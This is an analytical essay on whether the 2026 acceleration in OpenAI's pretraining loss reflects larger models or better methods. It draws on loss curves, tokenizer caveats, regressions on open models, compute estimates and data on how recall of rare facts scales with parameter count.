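Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of four to ten.

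The flat part of the curve matters most for the argument about GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Over most of that period, OpenAI's best score on Epoch AI's index rose by more than 20 points. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. The base models also seem to have shrunk, if Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o is roughly right.

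OpenAI built o3 on a base model that predicted code only slightly better than GPT-4's. That supports the weak version of the argument, because OpenAI made large gains without a much better predictor and probably without a larger one. GPT-4's base model might also have become something like o3 with the same reasoning training. But two networks with the same loss on code can differ in other ways, such as how much written reasoning was in their training text.

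The steep part of the curve fits better with the view that size matters, because it began when OpenAI returned to large pretraining runs. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the public record already explains most of it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model internally named Spud followed around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had saved up, and used computing power that was already available for a successful run, perhaps enlarging the model in several stages. About five or six months separate Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was enough time for another one.

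If gw is right, bigger networks and better methods arrived together, and we can't tell from the curve how much each contributed. By the loss formula fitted to Chinchilla-style networks, limited size and limited text together account for only about 0.08 of GPT-4's loss. If so, scaling alone could not have lowered the loss by 0.15, and better text or methods must account for part of the drop. This is only weak evidence, because the formula describes ordinary text and OpenAI measured loss on its own code.

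### Problems with the measurement

The flat part of the chart may be less flat than it looks. Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose a piece of code takes 100 tokens with the old tokenizer and 90 with the new one. A model with an average loss of 0.91 per old token has a total loss of 91, which is 1.01 per new token. A new model with a loss of 0.904 per new token would have a total loss of about 81, roughly a tenth lower, but the chart would show almost no change. Comparisons between GPT-4o, o1 and o3 avoid this problem if they use the same tokenizer.

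Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised a different objection to the steep part, which is that recent models train on more code, so they would improve faster on a test made of code than on other text. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample is small.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of open base models on web pages, code and a third mixture of texts, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses were closely correlated, and his results were similar whichever one he used. This makes Ord's explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because Ivanov could not test OpenAI's models.

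### Why ability did not jump when the loss did

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break in early 2026. If loss measured everything that matters, both would show one, because OpenAI's models would have improved slowly until then and very quickly afterwards.

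Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December 2026. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they can use many tokens of output. Improving the second ability can raise test scores a lot while the base model's loss barely changes. The balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models. If better reasoning produced most of each year's gain until 2025 and better base models produced most of it afterwards, the total could have risen steadily. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that had less review than its full reports.

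Ivanov's data allow a rough estimate of how much models improve without a lower loss. He took 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. If two models have base models with the same loss, the one released a year later scores 6.9 points higher on average. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of the progress (52%, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in loss.

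The other half came with better base models. Larger networks can lower the loss, but so can longer training, better text and better designs. Size, by lowering the loss, therefore accounts for at most about half of these models' progress, and probably much less. The result is based on only 19 models, and Ivanov doubts whether it applies to the leading closed models.

### What would separate size from method

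Raschka wants to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of release dates. That would show whether the recent models are better than their compute alone would predict. It would not isolate the effect of size, because compute can go into more parameters or more training text. To isolate that effect, OpenAI would have to publish each model's total and active parameters, number of training tokens and mix of training text.

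An experiment would be better still. A developer could train four networks, using the old and the new methods at both the old and the new size. Suppose the losses came out like this:

| | Old methods | New methods |
|---|---|---|
| Old size | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| New size | 0.87 | 0.78 |

In this invented example, the larger size lowers the loss by 0.03 or 0.04 and the new methods lower it by 0.08 or 0.09, so the methods would matter more. They would also help the larger network slightly more than the smaller one. The developer would have to give all four networks the same post-training to find out whether the finished models differed in the same way. Companies run small versions of such tests to plan their training, but they rarely repeat their largest runs with methods they know to be worse.

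### Anthropic's losses and training compute

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. The two companies measured loss with different code, so we can compare how fast the curves fall but not how low they are. Before 2026, Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Anthropic's decline also seems to have sped up during 2026, although less clearly than OpenAI's.

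Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that it leaves out much of what makes models capable, because large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved them while barely changing the loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. As with GPT-4o and o3, training after pretraining greatly improved models that started from about equally good base models.

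Pachocki had suggested that companies limit how low their models' losses may go until they understand and monitor AI better. Kaplan objects that a developer could change the loss by adjusting the training mixture or the test format. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite loss, however capable it is, because it gives zero probability to every token containing that letter. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

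Kaplan also writes in his article that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in models' capabilities, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has clarified that this figure includes post-training (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). The reported figures for GPT-4 imply about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining. These Claude models are vastly more capable than GPT-4 and used less than five times as much compute, which is good evidence that GPT-4 was far from the best model that could have been trained with its compute.

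Training compute alone does not determine a model's parameter count. A budget of 10²⁶ operations could train a network with 280 billion active parameters on 60 trillion tokens, or one with a trillion active parameters on 17 trillion. A mixture of experts could have several times as many parameters in total. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes from prices and hardware, lowered his guess for the Opus 4 models from 650 billion active parameters to perhaps 450 billion in a reply to backslashN. He did so because of a single remark about compute, and he had to change several other assumptions as well. At the ratio of total to active parameters he assumes, 450 billion active parameters would mean about 3.6 trillion in total, twice GPT-4's reported size.

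Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the year's models, so, as Nesov points out, Mythos Preview and the Fable models could have used more than 10²⁶ operations without contradicting it. The statement may therefore leave out the models most likely to show what extra size can do. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

### Rare facts

Size most reliably affects how many obscure facts a model can recall. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2022 that models struggle to learn facts that appear in few training documents. For thousands of trivia questions, they counted the documents in the training data that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. Larger models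 in the same family did better than smaller ones. A network can't work out a person's birthplace from general principles, so it has to store the fact, and each parameter holds only a few bits.

Better training has raised scores in mathematics much more than it has raised recall. Google gave its Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, released less than a year apart, the same two tests:

| Model | SimpleQA (facts) | MATH (competition mathematics) |
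|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 5.3% | 49.4% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 9.2% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 4.0% | 75.6% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 6.3% | 83.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 10.0% | 89.0% |

At 27 billion parameters, the new training methods removed three quarters of the errors in mathematics but raised the factual score by less than one point. The smallest Gemma 3 model in the table beat the largest Gemma 2 model by 20 points in mathematics but scored less than half as high on facts. Within Gemma 3, the factual score at 27 billion parameters was two and a half times the score at 4 billion. Google trained all the Gemma 3 models partly on a larger model's predictions, so distillation evidently passed on mathematical skill much more easily than obscure facts.

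Experiments on individual networks mostly agree. In 2023 Tian Jin and colleagues compared models of different sizes and removed parameters from trained ones. Removing more than 30% of the parameters clearly damaged recall of facts from pretraining, but models that lost 60 to 70% could still mostly use information in the prompt. *Mixture of Parrots* likewise found that the benefit of extra experts levelled off for reasoning but not for memory.

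Reasoning does depend on size to some extent, however. Jin and colleagues' tasks needed only short answers, and compression can severely damage long written solutions. GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, reasoned better than GPT-4o. The largest Gemma 4 model was far better than the small ones at difficult command-line tasks. The Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 results might differ for work that is harder to score than mathematics.

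Developers can improve a model's reasoning more than its recall without adding parameters. New training methods have repeatedly produced better reasoning at the same size, but no method can make a full network store many more unrelated facts. A model can look facts up instead. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's answers, with web search switched on, were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. GPT-4 already stored more facts than any person knows, so a lack of facts is unlikely to be why it failed to work at a human level.
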